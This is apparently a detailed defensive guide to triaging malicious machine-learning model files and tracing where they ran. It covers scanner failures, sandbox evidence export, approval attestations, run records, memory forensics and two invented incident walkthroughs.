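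ModelScan called an internal NumPy function that newer versions lack, and it stopped before examining the file. Its detailed output listed 0 issues and 0 scanned files, and showed the error separately. ModelScan sets no upper limit on the NumPy version, so a standard installation included an incompatible one. A similar report, *PoC*, attributes the error to every version from NumPy 2.0 onward, but the scan with 2.2.0 succeeded.

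The exit code, a number that a program returns when it ends, would have shown that the scan had failed. Protect AI's *ModelScan* returns 0 only when a scan completes with no findings, and the failed scan returned 3. That code officially means that the tool received no supported files, so an analyst would have needed the error message to find the real cause.

### The analysis record

Results from other scanners can also mislead. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2873* (2026), Picklescan before version 1.0.3 could fail to read a crafted PyTorch file and still report 0 infected files. Fluid Attacks' *Lack of data validation In picklescan* says that Picklescan marks unknown functions as "suspicious" without counting them as issues. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* explains that a file on the hub with no scan badge may be waiting for a scan, or the scan may have failed. The hub also rescans at each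 commit, so a badge applies to only one revision.

An analysis record should let another analyst repeat the examination and see where it stopped.

| Field | What to write down | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | The digest of every file examined | Nobody can connect the result to a file |
| Tool and rules | The tool's version and the version of its rule set | A responder can't tell whether the tool knew about an attack |
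| Settings | The full command and any configuration file | A repeat scan may be stricter or looser |
| Environment | The digest of the sandbox image, and whether it had a GPU | A faulty library version goes unnoticed |
| Loading function | For example, torch.load with `weights_only=True` | A protection may have stopped hostile code before it acted |
| Inputs | Every message or data file given to the model | Nobody knows which triggers the analyst tried |
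| Coverage | The names of files scanned, skipped and failed, and any limit reached | An unread file passes for a clean one |
| Outcome | The exit code, all findings and warnings, and the digest of the raw report | A summary hides "suspicious" entries |
| Time and analyst | Start and end in UTC, and the person or service responsible | Responders can't match the result with other logs |

Existing formats cover much of this. OASIS Open's *STIX v2.1* (2025), a standard for exchanging information about attacks, has a record type for malware analysis that also works for harmless files. Its fields cover the product, its engine and detection rules, the configuration, the virtual machine, extra software, times and result. But a record can be valid with only identifiers, dates, the product's name and either a result or the captured evidence. The record type also has no built-in fields for the loading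 function, the inputs or skipped files, so the analyst has to add them as an extension.

Cosign, a tool for signing container images, has a scan result format that records the version of the scanner separately from the version of its vulnerability database. A model scanner's record needs to list the program and rule versions separately too if the rules can change while the program stays the same.

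Palo Alto Networks' *Viewing Scan Results* describes a commercial model scanner's log, which records results as ALLOWED, BLOCKED or ERROR and counts the files scanned and skipped. However, the published list of fields contains no file digest, and its example of a model version is "main", a branch whose contents can change. An analyst who uses such a product should therefore save the file digests alongside its log. *ModelAudit* handles coverage better because it reports an incomplete read or an exhausted limit as a gap in the analysis.

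### Getting the evidence out

The analyser has no network card and no writable shared folder, so it needs another way to send out its results. A virtual serial port suits the system call trace. The tracer sends lines of text through the port, and the host appends them to a file without interpreting them or sending anything back. Code that later takes over the virtual machine can add false lines but can't erase the lines already sent.

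Larger items can go onto a blank virtual disk of fixed size, which the host attaches to the virtual machine but not to the container inside it. After the run, the host detaches the disk and gives it, read-only, to a small reader machine that also has no network access or secrets. The host should never mount this disk, because a sample that escaped from the container could have written a malformed file system meant to exploit the next computer that opens it.

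Neither route leads to the internet, but the contents remain hostile. The reader should limit their size, turn control characters into plain text and put recovered files in encrypted storage.

Investigators normally collect first what will disappear first. For a model file, the order is:

1. During the run, send out the system call trace, every attempted connection, and the start and end of each process. The process entries give the process tree.
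2. When the loader ends or reaches a limit, record its exit status and the reason it ended. Then pause the container, so that no process the sample left behind can keep working.
3. If the case warrants a memory image, have the host pause the whole virtual machine and save its memory before anything else changes.
4. Let the virtual machine continue with the container still paused, and copy new and changed files to the evidence disk. If the sample may have taken over the virtual machine, leave it paused and recover the files from its saved disk and memory.
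5. Shut the machine down, compute a digest of each piece of evidence and check on another machine that everything is readable.
6. Delete the environment and record the time.

The temporary folder is easy to lose because a container's temporary memory disappears when its main process ends. A small wrapper should therefore start the loader, record its exit status and keep the container running until the files have been copied out.

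The evidence also needs a signature, but the signing key must stay out of the sandbox, or hostile code could use it to sign a false report. The recommended setup for cicd-sensor, a monitor for automated build jobs, signs the monitor's evidence in a separate job that runs afterwards. Triage can do the same on the reader machine's side of the boundary.

in-toto, an open framework for attestations, offers a format for this evidence. Patel, Nadgowda and Yelgundhalli, in *Runtime Trace*, define fields for the monitor, the processes, the network activity and the files accessed. The format treats a missing network list as equal to an empty one, so the list alone can't show whether the sample made no connections or nobody was watching for them. A further field, the trace policy, identifies the events that the monitor was set to record. It is optional in the format but should be compulsory in triage.

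The choice of tracer affects the file digests too. A tracer like strace can pause a program while computing a file's digest. Patel and colleagues warn that eBPF can't, so the file may change between when the program uses it and when the tracer computes the digest.

### When to freeze instead of destroy

Deleting the virtual machine quickly protects the host and later samples, but it also erases anything the analyst didn't think to collect. The host can avoid most of this conflict by pausing the machine, saving its memory and disk to evidence storage, and then deleting it. This may take a few minutes longer, but the sample gets no extra running time.

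The host should destroy the environment after the normal export if the run ended as expected, the trace is complete and there was no alarm. It should freeze the environment if:

- the trace shows hostile behaviour or an unexplained connection attempt
- a process opened a decoy credential
- the tracer stopped or its record has a gap
- the loader crashed and the analyst can't explain why

Software should apply this rule so that a hostile process doesn't keep running while someone finds the analyst. A run that merely reaches its time limit usually needs only the normal export and a longer second run.

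Saving every environment would waste storage. Keeping one 4 GB memory image for each of five repositories a week would add about 1 TB a year, mostly from harmless models. In a suspicious case, though, the image is worth keeping because memory may contain decrypted code or stolen data that never appeared in a file. Analysts should study copies of the image and never restart the original.

If there are signs that code has reached the host, responders need to examine the host as well as the saved virtual machine. The team should disconnect the host, stop all other runs on it and not rebuild it until responders have finished.

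### The approver record

The analysis record contains findings, while the approver record explains why someone accepted the remaining risk and for what purpose.

| Field | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Requester | Who wants the model, and for what task |
| Approver | A different person, with authority over the systems concerned |
| Owner | Who receives alerts and answers for the model after admission |
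| Files | The digest of every file covered by the decision |
| Evidence seen | The digests of the reports that the approver actually read |
| Decision | Reject, hold or admit, with the time and the reason |
| Permitted uses and environments | The task, the data and the machines |
| Conditions | Settings that must stay in force, such as no outbound access |
| Exceptions | The rule set aside, the reason, and who accepted the risk |
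| Expiry | The date after which nobody may load the model without a new decision |

The University of Oxford asks for several of these items, along with a risk rating and a plan for returning to an earlier version. Under its checklist, approval pauses if the organisation can't trace where the model came from and what it was trained on, if the model hasn't behaved acceptably in realistic tests, including adversarial ones, or if it lacks a named owner, a documented version or a review date.

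Asking about training data is reasonable, but requiring an answer would block many public models, because their publishers don't disclose it. An organisation that wants to use such models will regularly have to make exceptions. Each exception should have a specific reason and expire when the approval does. "Needed for the project" is not specific enough, because it applies to every request.

### People, policy or both?

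An automatic policy is fast and treats every request alike. Cloudsmith's *Securing LLM dependencies against serialisation attacks* gives an example policy that blocks any Hugging Face model unless the hub's scan is complete and marked safe. Automatic decisions can also be easier to reconstruct than human ones. Gradle's *Policy Scan Predicate* describes a product that saves each policy's result with a copy of the policy as it stood at the time.

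The Cloudsmith rule, however, would admit any malicious model that the hub's scanners pass, and those scanners missed most of the 41 that Ali and Case found. An attacker who knows the rule can also keep changing an upload until it passes.

A person can read a chat template, recognise a harmless use of getattr and judge whether the task justifies the risk. But human review takes time, and reviewers under pressure may approve reports they haven't read. Two reviewers may also decide similar cases differently. Human sign-off adds no information if the approver sees only a green tick.

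A mix of automated and human decisions is the best choice for most organisations. Software should reject known attacks and hold every model with an incomplete report. It should admit a model without review only if a person has already approved the same digests for the same use. All other models go to an approver.

The mixed approach can still become less effective if approvers routinely accept whatever the software hasn't rejected. One remedy is to make them name the finding that most influenced their decision. A team can also occasionally submit a harmless test model with an obvious warning sign and check whether the approver notices it.

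### Enforcing the decision

An approval in a spreadsheet doesn't prevent anyone from loading a different file. SLSA's *Verifying artifacts* says provenance "doesn't do anything unless somebody inspects it", and the same is true of an approval. That inspection has to use digests, because Unit 42 found that attackers can exploit organisations that fetch models by name alone.

SLSA's *Verification Summary Attestation* is an in-toto format for recording approval decisions. A verifier examines the evidence and signs a result that other systems rely on. The attestation lists the file digests and identifies the verifier, the policy and the evidence. Its result is either PASSED or FAILED, with no value for "hold", so a model on hold should have no passing attestation.

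Conditional approvals need more care because a program that reads the attestation must ignore any field it doesn't recognise. The format lets an organisation add its own fields, but if an approver wrote "test machines only" in one, a standard checker would skip it and treat the approval as general.

The approver can avoid this by putting the limit in a field that a standard checker reads. One such field identifies the resource the file may serve as. Another holds the level of checking the file has passed and accepts custom labels that don't start with `SLSA_`. A production server that requires the label `TRIAGE_PRODUCTION` would then refuse a file labelled `TRIAGE_TEST_ONLY`.

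The format has no field for an expiry date either, and version 1.1 made the time of verification optional. An organisation should require that time and set a maximum age in its own checker.

Before loading a model, the server should:

1. Compute the digest of every file in the model's folder, and refuse the model if any file is missing from the attestation.
2. Verify the signature with a key that an administrator installed in advance, and confirm that the key belongs to the expected verifier.
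3. Check that the type of attestation, the resource and the label match this server and this use.
4. Confirm that the result is PASSED, that the approval is recent enough and that nobody has revoked it.
5. Load the files from the same read-only copy that it has just checked.

Organisations that use Kubernetes can build on existing tools. Alauda's *Vulnerability Scanning and Verification* describes how Trivy scans a container image, Cosign attaches the signed result, and Kyverno, which enforces rules in a cluster, validates it. This can protect a model stored inside the image, but not weights that the container downloads after it starts, so the program that serves the model needs its own check.

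According to SLSA, a signed approval also does not protect against a dishonest or compromised verifier. An append-only log makes such abuse easier to discover. Each new entry contains the digest of the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks the link to the next. An administrator who controls the whole log could recompute every later digest. To expose such tampering, the organisation should regularly copy the newest digest to a system that other people run. Corrections and revocations are added as new entries, so the original decision stays visible.

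### A worked record

The record below is for a fictional model that sorts customer support messages into 12 categories. The SHA-256 digests are shortened here, but a real record needs all 64 characters of each.

| Stage | Entry |
|---|---|
| Receipt | December 1, 2026, 09:12 to 09:14 UTC. Repository example-lab/ticket-sorter, revision 5d20…e91b. The service account triage-fetch downloaded it for Ana Ruiz, support tools. Unsigned. Provenance record P-0412 |
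| Files | pytorch_model.bin, 90,846,511 bytes, a41c…77d0. labels.npy, 18,560 bytes, 09be…f3a2. Also config.json, tokenizer.json and README.md, with digests in P-0412 |
| Size check | 22,700,000 parameters × 4 = 90,800,000 bytes. The archive's pickle and directory take up the other 46,511. Labels: 12 × 384 × 4 bytes, plus a 128-byte header, = 18,560 |
| First scan | 10:02. ModelScan 0.8.8, built-in rules, default settings, image 61fe…20c8 with NumPy 2.4.6. No issues, but exit code 2 and an error on labels.npy. **Hold** |
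| Second scan | 10:40. Same command, image b7d3…915e with NumPy 2.2.0. No issues, exit code 0. Skipped the JSON files and README.md, which the analyst, Tom Beck, read in full |
| Restricted load | 11:05. PyTorch 2.10.0, `weights_only=True`, and NumPy with `allow_pickle=False`. CPU only, no network. Exit status 0 |
| Unrestricted load | 11:20. New environment, `weights_only=False`. Exit status 0. No unexplained files, processes or connection attempts |
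| Inference | 11:40. New environment, 200 invented messages, including empty and very long ones (input set T-07). Exit status 0, no unexplained behaviour. Not tested: GPU, other dates, other triggers |
| Export | Complete traces and process trees, no unexpected files, and the test lookup present in each connection log. No memory image. Evidence bundle e2b8…4c19. Last environment deleted at 12:06 |
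| Conversion | 13:10. New environment. Beck converted the weights to model.safetensors, 90,810,240 bytes, c85a…1e6f. Every value matches the original. Deleted at 13:31 |
| Decision | December 2, 09:30. Maria Lund, security, read both scan reports and all three run reports, and **admitted** model.safetensors, labels.npy, config.json and tokenizer.json. Owner: Ana Ruiz |
| Permitted use | Suggesting categories for invented test messages on the server group test-3 |
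| Conditions | CPU only. No outbound access. Remote model code off. `allow_pickle=False` for labels.npy |
| Exception | The publisher doesn't disclose the training data. Lund accepted this because a wrong suggestion does no harm in the test and the model receives no customer data |
| Expiry | March 2, 2027 |
| Attestation | PASSED, label TRIAGE_TEST_ONLY, log entry 1187 |

If Beck had written only "ModelScan, clean" after the first scan, nobody would have known that the scan had not read labels.npy. Lund's approval covers only the converted weights, so a server that checks digests will refuse the original pickle, which stays in evidence storage. Ruiz will need a new approval to use the model on real customer messages, even though the files are the same.

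### When to examine a file again

New information can undermine an approval even if the file hasn't changed. On June 30, 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-71355* (2026) warned that Picklescan before version 0.0.25 missed some dangerous NumPy functions. Thirteen days later, the OSV notice reported a different flaw in every version before 1.0.3, so a file that passed version 0.0.25 needed another scan. An organisation that records tool versions can find the affected approvals with one search and rescan only those stored originals, instead of having to rescan everything.

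The following events should also trigger a new examination:

- The publisher releases a new revision, or someone converts or fine-tunes the model. Protect AI recommends scanning after training and again before deployment.
- Researchers find a flaw in the loader, the tracer or the sandbox that the analyst relied on.
- The hub removes the repository, or someone reports the uploader or the parent model.
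- The owner wants to give the model sensitive data, tools, a network connection or a GPU.
- The model does something in use that the analyst never saw in triage, such as starting a process.
- The approval is about to expire.

The amount of work depends on the trigger. When the scanner improves, a rescan of a few minutes is usually enough, and the approval can remain valid in the meantime. If there is evidence of hostile code, the approver should revoke the approval before investigating. Revocation prevents new loads but doesn't stop a model that is already in memory, so someone also has to find and stop every running copy.

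## How can a responder find out where the file ran?

*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, an advisory from March 30, 2026, gives the fake model's repository, the file's name and size, and the attacker's address and port, but no digest. The uploader made 12 commits in two days, the last five within 11 minutes, so there may have been several versions of the file, as with the Mir2k models.

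A responder who receives such an advisory has to find out whether the file reached the organisation and whether anyone loaded it. If someone did, the responder also needs to know which machines loaded it, what they had access to and what the file did there. The advisory recommends looking for connections to the attacker's address and for shells started by Python. The first check finds only connections that are still open, and the second needs a process history that many machines don't keep.

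### The run record

A run record links a file's digest to the machine and process that loaded it and the time it was loaded. The program that checks a model's approval before loading is the best one to write this record because it has already computed the digests. It should send a start entry to a log on another machine, wait for confirmation, load the model, and then send an end entry. If it wrote the record only after loading, hostile code in the file could block or alter the record. A start entry without an end entry means that the load crashed, is still running or was interfered with.

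A useful entry contains:

- the digest of every file loaded, and the number of the approval
- a permanent identifier for the machine, since names and network addresses get reused
- the process number and its start time, and the user or service account
- the loading function and its safety settings
- whether the process had a GPU and a network connection
- the names, but never the values, of the credentials it could use

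The list of credentials on the machine saves the most time in an emergency because it shows responders what to replace. A program can't always detect which credentials are on its machine, so the organisation should also keep a list for each type of server.

Run records take up little storage. At 2 KB per load, 10,000 loads a day would add up to about 7.3 GB a year, less than the average GGUF repository. Their main weakness is that they cover only programs that write them, so a researcher who calls torch.load in a personal script leaves no entry.

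### Other sources and their gaps

Without run records, responders have to combine sources that other teams keep for other reasons.

| Source | What it can prove | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Model registry | The organisation had a model with this name and version | It may list names without digests, and it doesn't show who loaded the files |
| Deployment logs | A server received a particular image or model version | They may give only a tag such as "latest", and old entries may be gone |
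| Cluster audit logs | An account created a container or read a secret | They don't show what happened inside the container |
| Endpoint telemetry | A program started another program or opened a connection | It may go back only weeks, and often omits ordinary file reads |
| Hub download cache | A copy of the file is on this disk | Users delete caches, and a download doesn't prove a load |
| Proxy logs | A machine fetched data from the hub | Encrypted traffic hides the file's name, and home networks bypass the proxy |
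| Notebook histories | A user typed the command that loads the model | Users can edit a notebook after running it, or run its parts in a different order |

A registry entry and the model file can be in different places. IBM's *Becoming the Trainer* (2025) shows that in MLflow, a common tool for tracking models, the registry points to an experiment run while the files are in separate storage. Someone could replace the stored file without changing the registry, so the responder has to recompute the file's digest.

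The hub cache is the quickest place to look for a known digest, because Hugging Face's library names large cached files by their SHA-256 digest and puts each revision in a folder named after its commit. A script can therefore search thousands of machines for a filename and compute digests only for the matches. A file's last access time is weak evidence that it was loaded, because backup software and virus scanners also read files.

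Proxy logs are more useful for large models than for small ones. A 4 GB download from the hub stands out even when the log records only byte counts, but the fake Qwen2 file was no bigger than a small web page.

Endpoint telemetry, the record that security software sends from each computer, is the best of these sources for finding out what hostile code did. It is less useful for identifying the file responsible, a problem Ali and Case also had with system calls. If one process loaded three models, telemetry may show a suspicious connection but not which model caused it.

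An attacker's commands can also look like ordinary work. Elastic warns that they may appear under a legitimate service account, because hostile code runs with the permissions of the process that loaded it. Responders should check cluster and cloud logs for what the account did after the file was loaded. Warning signs include permission checks the account had never made before, reads of many secrets and requests from a new address.

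A laptop that the organisation doesn't manage may not appear in any of these sources. Responders then have to ask its owner, and they will get more honest answers if the organisation doesn't punish people for unapproved downloads.

For each machine, the team should record "loaded", "stored", "not found" or "no data". "Not found" is justified only if the data source covered that machine for the whole period since the file first became available. Telemetry that goes back 14 days can't rule out that the file was loaded 20 days ago.

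### What a memory image adds

A memory image is a copy of everything in a machine's memory at one moment. It may still contain evidence after someone has deleted the file, and it requires no logging in advance. Eckardt (2026) explains in *Python Object Introspection* that a container's restrictions often prevent attaching a debugger to a Python program inside it. Attaching one from the host can fail if the host and container have different software versions.

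Ali, Case and Ahmed (2025), in *Memory Analysis of the Python Runtime Environment*, describe how to reconstruct a Python program from such an image. Their tools, which extend the free memory analysis program Volatility 3, work as follows:

1. Find the structure in which the Python interpreter keeps its own state.
2. Follow the interpreter's lists of live objects to the sys module, which has a list of every loaded module.
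3. Read the functions, classes, variables and code in those modules.
4. For each thread, follow the chain of function calls that haven't finished, and read the local variables of each.

The researchers tested the tools on four malicious Python programs, none of them a model file. The tools recovered an attacker's cryptocurrency wallet address and several encryption keys, and most runs took between 3 and 19 seconds. The reported extraction accuracy of 100% doesn't establish that the tools found every object, because the measure divides the number found by the number expected and caps the result at 100%. In one program the tools found 22 functions where the source code had 13, and a surplus like that could hide a missing one.

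The contents of a memory image depend heavily on when it is taken. Images taken while the ransomware GonnaCry was encrypting files contained the current key and the original text of the file being encrypted. After the encryption function had finished, its call no longer appeared in the call chain and the program had cleared several variables, but the latest key was still recoverable. A function called by a pickle also finishes before loading ends, so a memory image taken hours later may contain nothing from the call itself. Modules the function imported and programs it started are more likely to remain.

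Those programs may not be written in Python. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes malicious PyTorch files that download and run a remote access trojan, in one case written in Go. Responders should save the whole machine's memory, because the Python process's memory would not contain the trojan. They also need different tools to examine a Go trojan in memory, which Ali, Case and Ahmed described in a 2026 paper on Go malware.

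Memory can also show which software a program had loaded. Ali and Case (2026) showed how to recover an application's packages and their versions after an incident in *Post-Incident Runtime SBOM Generation from Python Memory*. They tried the method on 51 applications, including machine learning platforms. In one case, six applications depended on a package with vulnerable functions, but only one called those functions. A responder could use the same method to check whether a server had loaded both a vulnerable version of Transformers and the kernels package that CVE-2026-4372 requires.

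If the model file is gone, parts of it may still be in memory. *Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, 2026) presents a tool that recovers a model's structure and calculations so that investigators can test it for a backdoor.

Ali and Case, the researchers closest to the problem, have not yet published a test of memory forensics on a malicious model file. Ali's publications include memory analysis of Python and Go malware, but the pair's work on model files, including the DEF CON 34 poster *The Model Is the Malware*, uses live tracing. Memory images are worth saving in a serious case, but they don't replace run records.

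### Copies with new digests

Finding copies is the hardest part of the search because ordinary work on a model changes its digest. Conversion writes the same numbers in another format, quantisation stores them with less precision to save memory, and merging combines a model with another model or an adapter. Packing the files into a container image hides them in compressed layers, and the image's digest never matches that of a file inside.

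The program that makes a copy should therefore record the digests of its inputs and its output. The table shows the lineage of an invented document-ranking model, with shortened digests.

| Copy | Digest | Made from |
|---|---|---|
| pytorch_model.bin | a3f1…9c04 | Downloaded from the hub |
| model.safetensors | 5be8…21d7 | a3f1…9c04, by conversion |
| merged.safetensors | 7d20…e8b5 | 5be8…21d7 and an in-house adapter, c914…03fa |
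| ranker-q4.gguf | e06b…4f19 | 7d20…e8b5, by quantisation |
| Production image | f472…aa60 | e06b…4f19 and a base image |
| Notebook image | 19cc…d3e2 | a3f1…9c04 and a base image |

Suppose an advisory lists the digest a3f1…9c04. The responder searches the last column for it and finds the safetensors file and the notebook image. Repeating the search with each new digest leads to the merged model, the GGUF file and the production image. If the merge had no record of its inputs, the search would stop at model.safetensors and miss everything in production.

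Of the copies, only the notebook image still contains the pickle and its code, but the machine that did the conversion may also be compromised. The other copies may still have altered weights, or a malicious chat template if the conversion copied it.

People may forget to declare an input. A PyCon US talk introduces SBOMit, a project that builds a list of components from signed evidence of what a build did, including the files it opened. The same approach could detect a model file that nobody declared.

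If a link is missing, a responder can sometimes restore it. Plain conversion keeps the numbers, so the tensors will match when compared one by one. Quantisation changes them, so the responder has to quantise the suspected original with the same tool version and settings, then compare the results. The responder has to unpack every layer of a container image, because a file deleted in a later layer is still present in an earlier one.

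### An invented incident with good records

The organisation in this example had approved the original pickle as an exception because a research notebook needed it. The file contains code that sends environment variables and saved credentials to an outside address, but only on a machine with a GPU, which the triage sandbox lacked. The notebook image is available on 29 servers with GPUs, and 12 production servers run the GGUF copy.

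| Time | What the responders do | What they find |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Read the advisory | The repository, the digest a3f1…9c04, the attacker's address and the need for a GPU |
| 09:10 | Stop the automatic deletion of logs and search the provenance records | One approved download, 40 days earlier |
| 09:20 | Follow the lineage | Five further copies. Only the notebook image still contains the pickle |
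| 09:30 | Revoke the approval and block the attacker's address | New loads fail, but running copies continue |
| 09:40 | Search the run records | Nine loads outside triage, on the notebook servers nb-2 and nb-5 |
| 09:50 | Search proxy logs and hub caches for direct downloads | One more copy, on a researcher's laptop |
| 10:00 | Disconnect the three machines and start saving their memory | The machines held 11 credentials |
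| 10:15 | Start replacing the credentials, from a clean computer | An unknown address used nb-5's storage key two days earlier |
| 11:00 | Read the storage service's log | The intruder copied one folder and changed nothing |
| 13:00 | Finish replacing the credentials | The old ones no longer work |
| 15:00 | Rebuild the three machines and put an earlier model into production | No machine still runs a copy |
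| Day 15 | Close the case | Nobody has tried the old credentials in the past two weeks |

The laptop's owner had downloaded the model directly from the hub. No run record shows whether the owner loaded it, so the team treats the laptop as compromised.

Six of the 11 credentials are from the servers (two storage keys, three hub tokens and a database password) and five are from the laptop. At 15 minutes each, replacing them takes one person 2 hours and 45 minutes. The team disconnects the machines first, because a hostile program still running could steal the new credentials too.

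The production servers never loaded the pickle, so their credentials are not at risk from its code. But the team still replaces their model the same afternoon, because it was made from a hostile publisher's weights. The team sends the copied folder to the legal department, which decides whether the organisation has to report the theft.

### The same incident without run records

The first half hour is the same, but at 09:40 the team has no run records to search. It turns instead to endpoint telemetry, which goes back 14 days, and then to deployment logs, which go back 30.

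| Time | What the evidence shows | Suspect machines | Suspect credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:40 | Telemetry shows nb-5 connecting to the attacker's address | 1 | 3 |
| 09:50 | A hub cache contains the file on the researcher's laptop | 2 | 8 |
| 10:30 | Deployment logs show that 18 notebook servers, including nb-5, started the image | 19 | 55 |
| 11:00 | For the ten days before those logs begin, nobody can rule out the other 11 servers | 30 | 84 |

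The greatest danger is stopping the investigation at 09:50, when the case looks small and nearly solved. The team would miss nb-2, which last loaded the file 20 days earlier, and the credentials stolen from it would still work.

Disconnecting all 29 notebook servers would halt the research group's work, so at noon the team disconnects only nb-5 and the laptop and blocks outbound access from the other 28 servers. Replacing 84 credentials takes 21 hours of work, so two people finish on the second day. If each server has 256 GB of memory and the laptop has 32 GB, saving all of it would require about 7.5 TB of storage, compared with 544 GB in the first version, so the team saves only the memory of nb-5 and the laptop.

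On the second day, notebook histories show that two people loaded the model on nb-2. The histories can't rule out that it also ran on the other 27 servers, because users could have deleted a notebook or run a script instead, so the team rebuilds all 29. Hugging Face's responders made a similar choice in July 2026.

In the final report, the team can name two servers that loaded the file but has to describe the other 27 as possible cases. If the lineage had been missing too, the team might never have connected the production model with the advisory, and 12 servers would still be using the hostile publisher's weights.

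### What current guidance asks for

NIST SP 800-61 Revision 3, the US standards agency's guide to incident response, applies to computer incidents in general. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) adapts its six functions to AI. Several of the recommendations would have helped in the invented incident:

- **Govern.** Decide in advance who may put new model weights into production.
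- **Identify.** Keep an inventory of datasets, model files, prompts and dependencies.
- **Protect.** Encrypt saved models and limit access to the services that run them.
- **Detect.** Monitor AI systems and keep the records that investigators will need.
- **Respond.** Return to a safe version of the model and revoke leaked keys.
- **Recover.** Rebuild from trusted copies and test them before full use.

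CoSAI also asks responders to copy the model weights before containment changes anything. In its sample table of roles, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline and an AI engineer does the work. Agreeing on these roles beforehand avoids an argument during an incident.

The framework is weaker on finding where a file ran. Its list of things to log includes the time, the user, and the model's name and version, but no file digest. Most of the list concerns prompts, answers and tool use, and it has no separate entry for loading a model. None of the framework's six sample playbooks covers a malicious model file. The closest deals with credentials stolen through a cloud metadata service. It would help after the theft, but not with finding the machines that ran the file.

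OWASP published a guide to generative AI incidents in July 2025. State of AI's *The AI Incident Response Playbook* adapts the OWASP and CoSAI guides for companies with 200 to 500 employees and no dedicated response team. Its first step is to classify the incident, and its examples of a security compromise are prompt injection, model extraction and jailbreaks. These examples don't include hostile model files, so a company that received one would have to add that case itself.

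Government guidance covers parts of the problem. The Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *AI Incident Response Playbook Template* defines an AI incident broadly enough to include a malicious model, but the situations it lists concern such things as personal information, inaccurate results and vendor breaches. CISA's July 2026 list of minimum elements for a software bill of materials is more useful for finding copies of the file. Real Python's *software bill of materials (SBOM)* explains that the list now requires a hash for each component and the stage at which the bill was produced. A responder could search these bills for the file's hash to find which products contain it, but the bills would not show which machines loaded it.

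CoSAI recommends practice exercises every quarter, and one good exercise is to trace where a model file ran. The organiser picks a harmless model that has been in use for several months, gives the responders only its original digest, and asks them to list every machine that loaded it or a copy. The organiser should choose some of those machines beforehand, including a laptop and a server that no longer exists, and check whether the responders find them.
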